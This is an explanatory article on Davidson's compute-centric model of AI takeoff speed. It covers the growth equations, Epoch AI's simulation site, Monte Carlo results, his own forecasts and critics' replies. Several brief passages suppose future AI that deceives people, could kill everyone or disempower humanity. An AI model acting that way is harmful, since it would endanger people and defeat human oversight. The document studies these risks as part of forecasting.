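Growth levels off because each extra percentage point of growth in algorithms adds only 0.625 of a point in the next round (0.5 × 1.25). If AI did more than 80% of the tasks, each point would add more than one, and growth would keep rising. When AI does all the tasks, growth keeps rising if r > 1, which is the condition for a software-only singularity.

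Bottlenecks make the effect smaller. In the CES formula with ρ at −0.5, the weight on AI's contribution falls as its work becomes plentiful. If AI puts ten times as much effort into each of its tasks as people put into each of theirs, its weight drops from 0.5 to

10^−0.5 ÷ (10^−0.5 + 1) = 0.24

Research input then grows by 43% on the first turn instead of 62.5%, and algorithmic efficiency by 54% instead of 78%. In the full simulation, AI's share of the tasks also rises from step to step, but here it stays at half.

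### Details added for realism

Training runs can use chips from earlier years, so the program distinguishes the stock of chips from annual production. When Davidson estimated how much computing power existed, he assumed the stock was about twice a year's production. If the stock starts at two units, a year of normal production would bring it to three. Doubled production would bring it to four, which is only a third more.

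New chip designs can take even longer to have an effect. Existing factories can produce some of them immediately, but others need new equipment, and the program has an optional delay between finishing a design and starting production. Better algorithms need no such delay because developers can run them on all their existing chips at once.

The *Takeoff speeds report* caps several kinds of spending. Spending on chips can reach at most 10% of world output, or about $10 trillion a year. Davidson started from the roughly 60% of output that goes to wages, then lowered it to 10% because running AI has other costs and AI might earn less than people do now. A single training run can use at most a tenth of the world's computing power, so it could cost up to 1% of world output. In most simulation runs, AGI arrives before spending on chips reaches its cap.

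Two other caps differ between the full report and Davidson's summary, so anyone using the model should check which values their version uses. The report limits hardware research to 3% of world output, which allows about 20 years of growth at 17% a year. The summary limits it to 1%, which allows about 15 years. The share of the world's compute that runs AI software researchers peaks at about 10% in the report and 20% in the summary.

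As a technology approaches its physical limit, the program lowers r by the same amount for each order of magnitude of progress, until r reaches zero at the limit. If a technology is six orders of magnitude from its limit and r is 2, r will be 1 after three orders of magnitude of progress. Davidson found that the limit on chips hardly affects the results if it is at least 1e25 FLOP per dollar, which is more than seven orders of magnitude beyond an A100 rented at $1 an hour.

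Finally, the program gives AI researchers their 60-fold advantage over people. The largest part, a factor of ten for speed, comes from the parallelisation penalty. Davidson cites an estimate that AI could think 1,000 times faster than a person. With λ at ⅔, 1,000 people working in parallel achieve only 100 times as much as one person (1,000^⅔). One researcher working 1,000 times faster avoids this penalty and achieves ten times as much as the group.

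He considered adding another factor of 100, because every copy of an AI could be as productive as the best human worker. That would have raised the advantage to 6,000. He left it out for research because he thought most researchers were already near the top of the world's productivity range. For goods and services, he doubted that AI could make everyone 100 times more productive without knowing the details of their jobs.

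### What Epoch AI built

An early version of the model ran in a spreadsheet, which Epoch AI replaced with a Python program. The accompanying website has three main sections, which Epoch AI described when it announced the site.

In the playground, users enter their own values for the model's inputs, then see graphs of the most important variables and tables that summarise the results. It also gives Davidson's preferred values and his reasons for them, and a separate tab covers additional inputs such as the physical limits. With his best guesses, takeoff lasts about five years. On the graph, the green line for algorithms turns almost vertical as AGI approaches, and the yellow line for hardware also steepens.

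The second section contains four reports:

- The Monte Carlo analysis summarises 10,000 runs with randomly chosen inputs. Epoch AI considered it especially important because it shows which scenarios are most plausible under the model.
- A second Monte Carlo analysis assumes that full automation requires less compute.
- The parameter importance analysis shows how much each input affects the results. Epoch AI called it "superficial".
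- The timelines analysis compares several scenarios side by side.

The third section describes the model mathematically, for readers with some background in economics or mathematics. It includes a diagram of the whole model, and clicking on a part brings up an explanation of how that part works.

People who want to do more can follow the instructions in Epoch AI's public repository to run the code on their own copy of the input spreadsheet. One command runs the model with best-guess inputs. Others test one input at a time, repeat the Monte Carlo analysis or compare nine scenarios. Users can also change how strongly the inputs vary together, for example, if they think a higher training requirement would make a wide gap more likely.

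The model can also produce results that don't involve percentages of tasks. Because it tracks computing power as well as AI ability, it can estimate the year in which the world could run 10 billion AGIs. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, this usually comes less than two years after someone trains the first AGI. The model also calculates "cognitive output", the number of remote human workers it would take to match the combined mental work of people and AI. Users can then measure takeoff as the time between AI doubling this output and multiplying it by ten.

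### Changing the gap and the training requirement

The effective FLOP gap and the AGI training requirement are the two most informative inputs to change. Widening the gap alone brings AGI sooner but makes takeoff longer. Lowering the requirement alone usually shortens takeoff, because AI reaches the 20% mark while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. Developers can then cross much of the gap by increasing that share.

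Davidson compared three combinations of the two inputs. Dividing the requirement by the gap gives the compute needed to reach the 20% mark:

| AGI training requirement | Effective FLOP gap | Compute for 20% of tasks | AI can automate all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 3 OOMs | 1e30 | 2038 |
| 1e36 | 4 OOMs | 1e32 | 2044 |
| 1e39 | 6 OOMs | 1e33 | 2050 |

In the last row, AGI needs a thousand times more compute than in the row above, but full automation comes only six years later. One reason is that the compute needed for 20% of tasks rises only tenfold, so AI starts speeding up research not much later. The comparison therefore does not show the effect of the training requirement alone.

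Some combinations contradict what people already know about AI. For example, a requirement of 1e30 with a gap of six orders of magnitude puts the 20% mark below the largest training run of 2022.

### What the graphs can hide

The playground gives exact dates and smooth curves for whatever values a user enters, which can make the results look more certain than they are. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson called his estimates for investment and research "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He kept two significant figures to avoid losing information, but thought one would be much more appropriate. A single run also gives no range of uncertainty, so users who want one have to look at the Monte Carlo reports or try many values.

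Some of the curves are easy to misread. The jump in investment at wake-up is Davidson's assumption, not a prediction of how investors will behave. He also treated growth in "spending" on chips as growth in the number of chips, and growth in FLOP per dollar as improvement in each chip, because he wanted to measure how much computing power the world could produce. The spending curve therefore doesn't forecast what companies will pay, since high demand makes chips more expensive. Davidson said this part of the framework felt "conceptually confused" and asked for suggestions.

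As Davidson warns in his summary, the curve for world output probably rises too fast because the program leaves out the time companies take to adopt AI.

Davidson also saw some risk that capability measures, such as the percentage of tasks AI can do, were "made-up concepts derived from a growth model but not grounded in reality". The model cannot predict when AI will be able to deceive people or understand its own situation, although these abilities may develop alongside the ones it tracks.

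### Whether the website is still maintained

When Epoch AI announced the website, it was still developing the model and wanted help running large Monte Carlo analyses more efficiently. Its code repository contains 692 recorded changes but no official release. In a notice at the top, Epoch AI describes the code as a work in progress that needs cleaning up and advises visitors not to look at it yet.

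The published results come from more than one version of the analysis. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045 as the median date for AGI, while Davidson's summary gives 2043 for full automation. A copy of the description was still online in April 2026 at the site's development address. It is unclear whether the playground still works at its original address or whether anyone maintains it.

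## What the model predicted in 2023

Davidson reached his estimate of three years through a series of calculations, each of which included something that the one before had left out.

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, worked out by hand | About 8 years |
| Human investment only, in the simulation | About 12 years |
| Simulation with AI automation and best-guess inputs | About 5 years |
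| Median of random runs, which have a narrower typical gap | About 4 years |
| The same, if research may be easier to automate than other work | About 3 years |

Practical delays account for the rise from 8 to 12 years, and letting AI do some of the work then cuts 12 years to 5. A footnote to the summary on Open Philanthropy's website has a toy model that explains the size of this saving. Let x be the share of tasks that AI cannot yet do, and suppose progress runs at a speed of 1/x. When AI does half the tasks, progress is twice as fast, as it would be if people simply moved to the other half. Crossing the last fraction f of the distance then takes f²/2 units of time, compared with f at a constant speed of 1:

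time without automation ÷ time with automation = f ÷ (f²/2) = 2/f

Takeoff covers the last 80% of tasks, so f is 0.8 and the ratio is 2.5. In this toy model, the first half of takeoff's distance takes three-quarters of its time.

The close match with the simulation is partly luck, since the toy model has no diminishing returns and no bottlenecks. An appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* compares several scenarios with and without the speed-up from automation, and the ratio varies a good deal:

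| Scenario | Years with automation | Years without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| Medium timeline, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| Long timeline, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 | 4.1 |
| Medium timeline, aggressive inputs | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Medium timeline, conservative inputs | 27.0 | 46.5 | 1.7 |

"Aggressive" inputs make takeoff faster, and "conservative" ones make it slower. The medium scenario takes 14 years without automation here, compared with 12 in the summary. The ratios for AI research tasks are lower, from 1.5 to 3.2, and all ten ratios average about 2.6. The last two rows matter more than the average. With every input at the aggressive or conservative end of Davidson's own range, the results are 0.4 and 27 years, almost 70 times apart.

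### How the random runs work

A single best-guess run doesn't reflect that spread, so Epoch AI also ran the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. For most inputs, half of the draws lie between Davidson's conservative value and his best guess, and the other half lie between that guess and his aggressive value. Within each half, the program spreads the draws evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4. For example, the returns to software research, r, range from 0.8 to 5, with a best guess of 1.25. A quarter of the initial draws therefore fall below 1, the threshold for a software-only singularity, and another quarter fall above 2.5.

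Draws for the AGI training requirement come instead from the probability distribution in Bio Anchors, with two changes. Davidson added one order of magnitude for AGI and cut from 10% to 4% the chance that training would need more compute than evolution used.

The inputs also vary together. If spending on software research grows quickly in a run, spending on hardware research usually does too. A high training requirement tends to come with a wide effective FLOP gap, since compute-intensive kinds of training might be necessary for the hardest tasks but not for the easiest 20%. A low requirement tends to come with faster growth in investment, because spending starts from a lower base. Davidson admitted in Open Philanthropy's footnotes that he had probably made these links too strong, which would exaggerate the extreme results. But no input can leave the range he gave it, which makes extreme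 results too rare.

Some draws contradict what people already knew about AI in 2022. If a set of inputs implies that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, the program draws the inputs again. It keeps the training requirement, however, because Cotra had already lowered the probability of requirements that developers had nearly reached, and redrawing would count the same evidence twice. So when the requirement is low, the program has to keep drawing until it finds a gap narrow enough to fit. This lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. At the speed of the best-guess run, crossing 3.3 takes about four years:

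5 years × 3.3 ÷ 4 = 4.1 years

The final year comes off because some runs make research on software and chips much easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

### The range of takeoff speeds

Epoch AI repeated the exercise with a lower distribution for the training requirement, because some people thought Davidson's median of 1e36 2020-FLOP was far too high. The median in this second set is about 1e31. (The website's *Monte Carlo analysis* refers to 2022 algorithms rather than 2020 ones, but two years of progress at Davidson's assumed rate is less than a factor of two.) The results of both sets, in years from 20% to 100%, are:

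| Percentile | All cognitive tasks, 1e36 | AI research tasks, 1e36 | All cognitive tasks, 1e31 | AI research tasks, 1e31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| 99th | 28 | 30.7 | 20 | 24.2 |

Davidson's summary puts the 90th percentile at about 11 years in one passage and at 12.5 in its tables. The mean is 5.1 years, well above the median, because the distribution has a long upper tail. Most takeoffs shorter than a year combine a small gap with plenty of room to increase the share of the world's chips used for one training run.

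Takeoff is slower for AI research tasks than for cognitive tasks in general because it begins earlier. In the main set, the median date for automating 20% of research tasks is late 2036, over a year and a half before the date for 20% of all cognitive tasks, but the dates for 100% are less than half a year apart.

All of these percentiles cover only the 89% of main runs in which AI automates everything by 2100. In 90% of the main runs, AI passes the 20% mark by early 2088, so at least one run in a hundred is still in the middle of a takeoff at the end of the century, more than a decade after it began. Leaving these runs out makes takeoff look slightly faster than it is in the full set.

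Other measures of takeoff have similar medians. AI takes 2.1 years to go from doubling the world's cognitive output to multiplying it by ten, and annual economic growth takes 2.4 years to climb from 5% to 20%. But the website classes 74% of the main runs as "slow takeoff" under Christiano's test, because world output completes a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling begins. The four years can begin before AI reaches the 20% mark, so a run can be slow by this test and still go from 20% to 100% in three years. Only 47% of the runs have an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. With the lower training requirement, the two figures fall to 49% and 32%.

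Davidson also looked at how fast things are changing at fixed times before full automation. The median doubling times, in years, are:

| Years before full automation | FLOP per dollar | Algorithmic efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Someone living through this would see little acceleration in the technology until quite late. Between ten and five years before the end, the doubling times for chips and algorithms fall by less than a fifth. The economy appears to speed up sooner, but the model leaves out delays in adopting AI. The program calculates each median separately, so the table need not match any single run.

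### The dates, and the comparison with Bio Anchors

| Percentile | AI can automate all tasks, 1e36 | AI can automate all tasks, 1e31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2025.7 | 2024.8 |
| 10th | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| 20th | 2032.7 | 2028.6 |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |

A training requirement 100,000 times lower brings the median date forward by just under ten years. In the main set, the median date for 20% of tasks is 2038.3, five years before the median for 100%, although the median takeoff lasts only 2.9 years. These figures are consistent because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, particularly when runs that start later also tend to last longer.

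With the same distribution of training requirements, Davidson's median is 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he attributes to Bio Anchors. (Cotra's own median of 2050 was for transformative AI, a less demanding milestone.) For the three combinations of fixed inputs that gave 2038, 2044 and 2050 in Davidson's simulation, Bio Anchors gives 2043, 2050 and 2062. His table lists the last gap as eight years, though the dates are twelve years apart.

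The largest cause of the earlier date is AI's contribution to research and economic growth before AGI, which Davidson credited with about six years. Another two years come from spending. In Bio Anchors, spending on the largest training run grows by only 3% a year once it reaches about $200 billion. Davidson expected it to keep doubling roughly every three years until it reached about 1% of world output. The option of running AI for longer to make up for less training also brings the date forward. Some other features of his model delay AGI, so these effects can't simply be added together.

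### Why a wider gap brings AGI sooner

The size of these shifts depends heavily on the effective FLOP gap, which has opposite effects on the length of takeoff and the date of AGI. Suppose AGI takes 1e36 2020-FLOP, and effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year before AI reaches the 20% mark and by 0.8 a year after it. (The second rate is that of the best-guess run, which crosses four orders of magnitude in five years. The first is a round number for illustration.) Starting from the largest training run of 2022, the two stages take:

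| | Gap of 4 OOMs | Gap of 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Years to reach the 20% mark | 15 | 11 |
| Years from 20% to 100% | 5 | 7.5 |
| Total | 20 | 18.5 |

Widening the gap by two orders of magnitude makes takeoff two and a half years longer but brings AGI a year and a half earlier, because those two orders of magnitude now fall in the fast stretch instead of the slow one.

From this, Davidson drew the broader conclusion that three claims are hard to believe together: that AI short of AGI will add tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars a year to the economy, that AGI does not take an extremely large amount of compute, and that AGI will arrive decades after such AI. If AI is worth that much, investors will spend heavily on it and AI will speed up research, so the largest training run will grow fast enough to produce AGI within about ten years. The weak point is the assumption that economically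 valuable AI is also useful for AI research, which Davidson acknowledged might be false.

The same reasoning raised his probability of AGI by 2060. Even if AGI takes an enormous amount of compute, AI that noticeably speeds up research might take much less, and developers could then reach AGI quickly. He thought that for AGI to stay out of reach until 2060, it would probably have to require a very large amount of compute, and AI that noticeably speeds up research would have to require almost as much.

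### Which inputs matter most

To find out which inputs drive the results, Epoch AI and Davidson moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while keeping the others fixed. Davidson ranked the most important for takeoff speed as follows:

1. The AGI training requirement
2. The effective FLOP gap
3. The parallelisation penalty, λ
4. The returns to software research, r
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
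6. How much the remaining human tasks hold back research, which depends on ρ
7. How far extra thinking time can reduce the training needed for full automation

The list omits the returns to hardware research and all of the growth rates for human investment. An input can rank high because the model is sensitive to it or because Davidson gave it a wide range, and the method does not separate the two. It also cannot detect inputs that matter only in combination.

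λ's third place is surprising because a stronger penalty and the higher r that goes with it cancel out when research grows steadily. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains that they do not cancel when growth suddenly speeds up, because a stronger penalty lengthens the delay before faster spending produces faster progress. In the earlier example, growth in annual hardware research spending jumps from 5% to 17%. Without a penalty, past research amounts to 20 times the current year's. With λ at ⅔, Davidson's rough best guess, effective research had been growing by only 3.3% a year, so past research amounts to 30 times the current year's (1 ÷ 0.033) and takes longer to outweigh. After eight years, FLOP per dollar is growing by about 45% a year with the penalty, compared with 55% without it.

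### Fitted numbers, guesses and the meaning of the median

Only one of the seven inputs on the list, the returns to software research, was estimated by fitting an equation to data, and Davidson then halved the result. The returns to hardware research are better supported by data than any other input, but they are not on the list. The training requirement, the gap and the growth of investment after wake-up are judgements based on indirect evidence. The summary also gives two values for the moment of wake-up, 6% of tasks in the main text and 3% in a footnote.

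Some of the support for the model comes from its structure. Growth models generally imply that automating both production and research would greatly speed up economic growth, and historical data show that more research has led to better chips and algorithms. This supports the conclusion that takeoff could be continuous and still last only a few years, but it is much weaker evidence that takeoff would last 2.9 years rather than six.

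The median is therefore what the model calculates from Davidson's beliefs about the inputs, not a frequency observed in real cases. Running the model more times would not make the forecast much more reliable. With about 8,900 completed runs, random sampling moves the median by roughly a tenth of a year at most, while replacing the distribution for one input, the training requirement, moves it by 1.2 years. More runs also cannot correct for anything missing from the equations.

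### Davidson's own forecast

Davidson adjusted the results by eye for what he thought was missing. His own distribution has almost the same median but puts more probability on both very short and very long takeoffs:

| Percentile | Simulation, years | Davidson's own view, years |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

He also gave a 3% chance of a takeoff shorter than 0.1 years, or about five weeks. For AI research tasks, his median was five years and his 90th percentile was 25 years.

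Davidson gave extra weight to short takeoffs mostly because capabilities might jump suddenly. In the model, capabilities improve smoothly with effective compute, so takeoff can be very short only if the gap is small or AI progress is very fast. In reality, a single discovery might carry AI across a wide gap. Davidson added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year to account for this.

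He estimated about a 6% chance of a substantial discontinuity around human-level AI, meaning a jump worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. He started from an AI Impacts study that found such jumps in 20 of 38 technological trends, or about half. He divided this by four because the researchers had gone looking for jumps. He divided by four again because general intelligence is a broad ability, recent AI progress had been fairly continuous, and a jump might not fall just before AGI. That left about 3%, which he doubled in response to an argument by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about the evolutionary step from chimpanzees to humans.

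He lengthened the model's long takeoffs by about 30% because developers take time to put AI to use in their own research, workers take time to move to new jobs, and someone has to gather training data. Unlike computing power, training data had not been doubling every one to three years. Adding 30% to 7.6 years gives the 10 years in his table. Adding 30% to 12.5 years gives only 16, so his figure of 20 includes a further allowance. At the median, the extra chance of a jump roughly offsets the extra delays. He assumed ordinary testing and gradual release, but left out the possibility that people would deliberately slow AI down because they feared a catastrophe.

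But he warned that there could be less time to respond to danger than these figures imply, because AI that gives a clear warning by misbehaving would probably appear after the 20% mark, and AI able to kill everyone would probably appear before the 100% mark. He also mentioned a simpler model in which AI has a single level of general ability, which gives a takeoff of six months to two years. He trusted it less because it ignores that AI will probably surpass people at some tasks long before others.

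### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson expected the next stage to be much shorter. He thought AI would probably go from matching human professionals to very significantly surpassing them at nearly all cognitive tasks in less than a year, unless people deliberately slowed it down. This was not his main subject, and he supported it with a brief calculation. AI algorithms were doubling in efficiency about once a year, and the first AGIs would increase the labour going into software research more than tenfold. Ten times the labour would cut the doubling time from a year to about five weeks. He expected it to fall to a month or less, since AGIs need no sleep and might think much faster than people.

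The yearly doubling is more optimistic than his main model, in which the algorithms relevant to AGI had been doubling in efficiency every two and a half years. From there, a tenfold increase in labour would shorten the doubling time to three months. But the increase would be at least tenfold, and the compute used to train AGI could run far more AI researchers than that requires. The number of chips would probably be rising quickly too, because AI would have been helping to design and manufacture them for years.

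What happens after the first doubling depends on whether progress can sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson put the chance of such a software-only singularity at about 65%. The *Takeoff speeds report* shows how he arrived at this, starting with improvements that only make existing abilities cheaper to run. Between 2012 and 2017, the computation needed to run an image recognition system of a given accuracy fell 18-fold. Comparing this with the growth in researchers gave an r of 2.9, which he then reduced in stages:

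- He lowered it to 2.2, because research on this particular problem had probably grown faster than research on computer vision as a whole.
- He lowered it to 1.7, because some of the gains came when researchers first began to care about efficiency.
- He lowered it to 1.1, because returns would fall as algorithms approached their limits.

Because r was so close to 1, self-sustaining progress from efficiency alone was about as likely as not. He expected that making AI more capable as well would help considerably, so he raised r to about 3 and the probability to 85%. He then lowered r to about 2 and the probability to 70% to account for the need for experiments. Improvements might also depend on ever more hardware, so he lowered the probability again, to 65%.

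If such a singularity happened, he expected it to continue for two or three orders of magnitude before progress began to slow. An improvement of two and a half orders of magnitude would be like having every AGI think 300 times faster. He had first estimated about five orders of magnitude, based on evidence such as past gains in image recognition and the distance to physical limits. He said at the time that he didn't "trust any of these lines of evidence".

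The obstacles to self-sustaining progress, such as the need for experiments and long training runs, could also delay superintelligence. A very low training requirement could delay it too, because if AGI took less than 1e28 FLOP to train, developers might not have enough chips to run many copies. Davidson still expected superintelligence within a year if such obstacles arose, though he did not simulate that case separately.

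## The first critics and the replies to them

Readers began testing the model as soon as the draft appeared in January 2023. Those who expected a slower takeoff mostly pointed to delays and shortages that its equations leave out, while others who expected a faster one thought Davidson had set the requirement for AGI too high, or that a new technique might make counting FLOP irrelevant. Even so, niplav (2024) called it the most fleshed-out model of takeoff in *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff*, and a later comment on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* described it as "still (unfortunately) the world's best".

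Two readers wrote full reviews. Scott Alexander's appeared in 2023, and Trent Kannegieter posted another that December with Davidson's encouragement. Kannegieter gave five reasons to expect AGI later than the model does:

- Language models lack abstract reasoning and common sense.
- High-quality training data are scarce.
- AI will raise economic growth more slowly than the model assumes.
- Adding researchers speeds up progress less than the model assumes.
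- The supply of advanced chips depends on Taiwan.

All five concern the date of AGI, and a later date does not always mean a longer takeoff.

### Gradual progress that is still fast

Alexander had previously called the kind of gradual progress that Davidson models "slow takeoff", and he wrote his review partly as penance. A "slow" takeoff can bring AGI earlier than a "fast" one. Suppose AI eventually makes the same sudden leap in two worlds. In the first, AI contributes nothing to research before the leap. In the second, it has helped a little for years. The second world is ahead at every date, so it reaches the leap sooner.

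The simulation behaves the same way when the difficulty of AGI stays fixed. According to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three years.

Alexander was more suspicious of the model's dates. He thought forecasters often adjust their inputs, without meaning to, until the answer matches what people around them already believe. The median of 2043 was close to the common expectation at the time, the 2030s or early 2040s. It also looked odd because Davidson's model adds acceleration to Cotra's Bio Anchors and so should give an earlier date than hers, but Cotra had by then moved her median to 2040, partly because she had read Davidson's work. Alexander was less cynical about the three-year takeoff because there was no accepted figure for it to match.

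This is a good reason to distrust the 2043 date, which depends on Cotra's distribution from 2020. Anyone who has since lowered their estimate of the training requirement should expect AGI sooner. The criticism is weaker against the takeoff estimate, because lowering the median requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the median date forward by ten years but shortens the median takeoff by only 1.2 years.

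Testing the model against the past would help address the suspicion. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the anonymous reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 and checking how well it predicted the next ten years. The reviewer thought this would be better than nothing, even though Davidson had probably chosen some inputs to fit those years. The reviewer also suggested weighting tasks by their value in 2000 or 2010, and looking for surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027.

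Alexander also tried the playground. He could easily move the date of AGI by changing the inputs, but the curve for algorithms nearly always shot upwards at the end. He could prevent this by making extra researchers almost useless or bottlenecks very severe. (He assumed the bottleneck input was ρ and wrote that values near zero make bottlenecks severe. In the model's formula, bottlenecks are weak when ρ is near zero and become severe as ρ gets more negative.) The playground's "conservative" settings also prevented it, even after he restored the inputs for researchers and bottlenecks to their usual values, so some of the less prominent inputs matter in combination.

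When Alexander asked why the curves level off after AGI, Davidson said that chips and algorithms approach physical limits, and that the model leaves out robots that build more robots and chips, because it was already too complicated. Including them would speed up growth after full automation but probably change the years before it much less.

### Whether 2020 ideas would have been enough

Kannegieter doubted the premise that enough compute would have made 2020 ideas sufficient for AGI, and thought reliable abstract reasoning was still a major breakthrough or two away. A reader called Nathan went further in the comments on that review, arguing that the field already had more data and compute than it could use well, and that only better algorithms could lead to AGI.

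Davidson replied that abstraction might come with scale. He argued that many of the weaknesses Kannegieter described become much less serious in larger models, and that a model that understands causes should be better at predicting unseen text. Kannegieter answered that current models may not have learned a skill even if it would help them predict text. Davidson accepted that AGI might need new algorithms, such as ones that improve memory, and that waiting for them could significantly delay full automation.

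The reasoning models that arrived in 2024 count somewhat against Kannegieter's objection, because developers built them from language models. But they also required a new training method, so they don't show that 2020 methods would have been enough.

If AGI does need ideas that nobody had in 2020, it will arrive later than the model predicts, by however long it takes to find them. Takeoff will be longer if the hardest tasks each need their own discovery. But if they all depend on one discovery, and developers already have plenty of chips when they make it, AI could cross most of the gap at once.

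### Sudden jumps and lower requirements

Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected such a discovery, and often compared it to the step from chimpanzees to humans. Brains had grown gradually for millions of years before one species suddenly learned to build cities and rockets. Paul Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for engineering. Humans may have improved so quickly because they were the first to develop an ability that evolution had not previously selected for, whereas AI developers work directly on the abilities they want.

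Davidson tried to repair the argument. He imagined that evolution had been selecting for speed and had produced cheetahs and falcons. Then, by accident, it produced humans, who were slow runners but invented cars and aeroplanes. In this story, a new approach suddenly beats a long line of gradual improvements at what evolution was selecting for. He thought he was about two or three times as likely to find such an argument if sudden jumps in AI were possible as if they were not. But the argument relies on a single imaginary case, and AI research differs from evolution in important ways.

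The comparison with evolution led him to double his estimated chance of a substantial jump, from 3% to 6%. He set a high threshold for such a jump, ten years' progress at once. If effective compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, ten years of progress amount to four orders of magnitude, which is his entire best-guess gap. A jump of two orders of magnitude would halve that gap but would not count. The chance of a jump large enough to shorten takeoff noticeably should therefore be higher than 6%.

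Davidson's forecasts seem to allow for jumps. He put the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year at about 15% without jumps and about 25% with them. A forum reader called Ben asked whether someone who thinks jumps are unlikely should expect a slower takeoff than the model predicts. Davidson said no, because the simulation already leaves jumps out. In his replies to Ben, he put the adjustment for jumps at 5 to 10 percentage points.

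Alexander thought that a new approach to AI could appear at any level of compute, so treating it as a narrow gap between two training requirements made little sense. He concluded that the model describes how the existing approach will develop and is of little use to people who expect a different one. That seems fair. The 10 percentage points are Davidson's judgement, and the simulation can't confirm them.

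The anonymous reviewer also thought there was a good chance that takeoff would come much sooner and faster than the model predicts, because a measure of algorithmic efficiency cannot capture tricks such as chains of thought. The reviewer added that some algorithms help more at larger scales. Comparing older networks with transformers, the reviewer calculated that ignoring this could understate the benefit of one such advance by a factor of 150 by the time training runs reach 1e36 FLOP. If three advances of that size were still to come, the factor would be several million.

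For niplav, three years was already fast, but takeoff might be a lot faster. One of niplav's reasons was the model's assumption that a human brain performs 1e15 operations a second. The figure comes from Bio Anchors, where it helps to set the training requirement, so a lower one would make AGI easier to train. Davidson agreed that this would matter. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gave his own probabilities for two different requirements:

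| Length of takeoff | Median requirement of 1e36 | Median requirement of 1e31 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Less than 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Less than 10 years | 80% | 90% |

### Data and training environments

The model has no input for data or the simulated environments where AI can practise. Davidson told Ben this felt like a significant limitation. Kannegieter thought random internet text was too poor to train AGI and that better data were scarce, especially for robotics and specialised knowledge.

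Davidson agreed about the direction of the effect, but thought that data written by AI might eventually be better than ordinary internet text. Kannegieter thought this would be difficult because each artificial example has to be true to the world and the whole collection has to contain the right mix of cases.

Chinchilla scaling gives a sense of what is at stake. A hundredfold larger training run needs ten times as much data, so crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude through physical compute alone would take 100 times as much:

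√10,000 = 100

To finish in five years, the supply of suitable data would have to grow 2.5-fold each year. If the supply only doubled every three years, finishing would take 20 years. These figures are too pessimistic, because better algorithms would cover part of the gap and developers can reuse data. But they show that a data shortage could matter more than most of the delays that critics discussed.

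Davidson suggested that a better model would have a combined gap, which developers could cross with either more compute or better data. Rising investment and help from AI would also speed up data collection, so including data could shorten takeoff if the supply grew quickly. He did not estimate the effect of data separately from the other delays he allowed for.

One forum commenter accepted that the model implies a very short step from AGI to superintelligence, but suggested that progress might slow at around human level, when AI has learned most of what human data can teach it. This would barely change the 20%-to-100% estimate but would lengthen the stage after it.

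### Delays in using AI and moving workers

If the model included the time companies take to adopt AI, AI would start helping with research later, and AGI and the end of takeoff would also come later. Davidson expected little delay in AI research or chip production. But he also noted that weak AI needs more adjustment than strong AI before it is useful, so AI's effects on the world might start late and then arrive together.

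The one-year limit in his definition of "readily" partly accounts for this by narrowing the gap. The reviewer objected that a delay and a narrower gap can lead to very different takeoffs. A software-only singularity, for example, requires each improvement to start helping almost immediately.

The reviewer's objection affects the last part of the curve much more than the years that Davidson was mainly trying to estimate. In the earlier example, AI researchers take a year to double cumulative research for the first time. With r at 1.25, the ninth doubling takes three months and later ones take even less. If every improvement also took three months to put into use, that delay would soon become the main limit, and progress could never become infinitely fast, though it could still be extremely fast by ordinary standards.

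AI companies might also keep their best systems for their own research instead of selling them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave a 15% chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before it could disempower humanity. Automating about 6% of cognitive tasks would add that much, but he expected AI to be able to perform at least 60% of them, and probably more than 85%, before it was that dangerous. He did not go higher than 15% because many people would be trying to make money from AI and many to stop it from becoming dangerous.

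Ben also asked about unemployment. In the model, when AI automates 20% of tasks, everyone who did them immediately moves to the other 80%. Davidson admitted that this is unrealistic if AI takes over a whole job such as truck driving, because the drivers would need time to find other work. The assumption is more reasonable for a programming assistant, whose users spend more time on the rest of their job. He expected AI research to look more like the second case, so he thought modelling the delay would lengthen takeoff only slightly.

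The CES formula gives an upper limit on the effect. With ρ at −0.5 and unlimited AI, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by 8 if people move to the other half. If nobody moves, it multiplies output by

(1 − 0.5)^(1/−0.5) = 4

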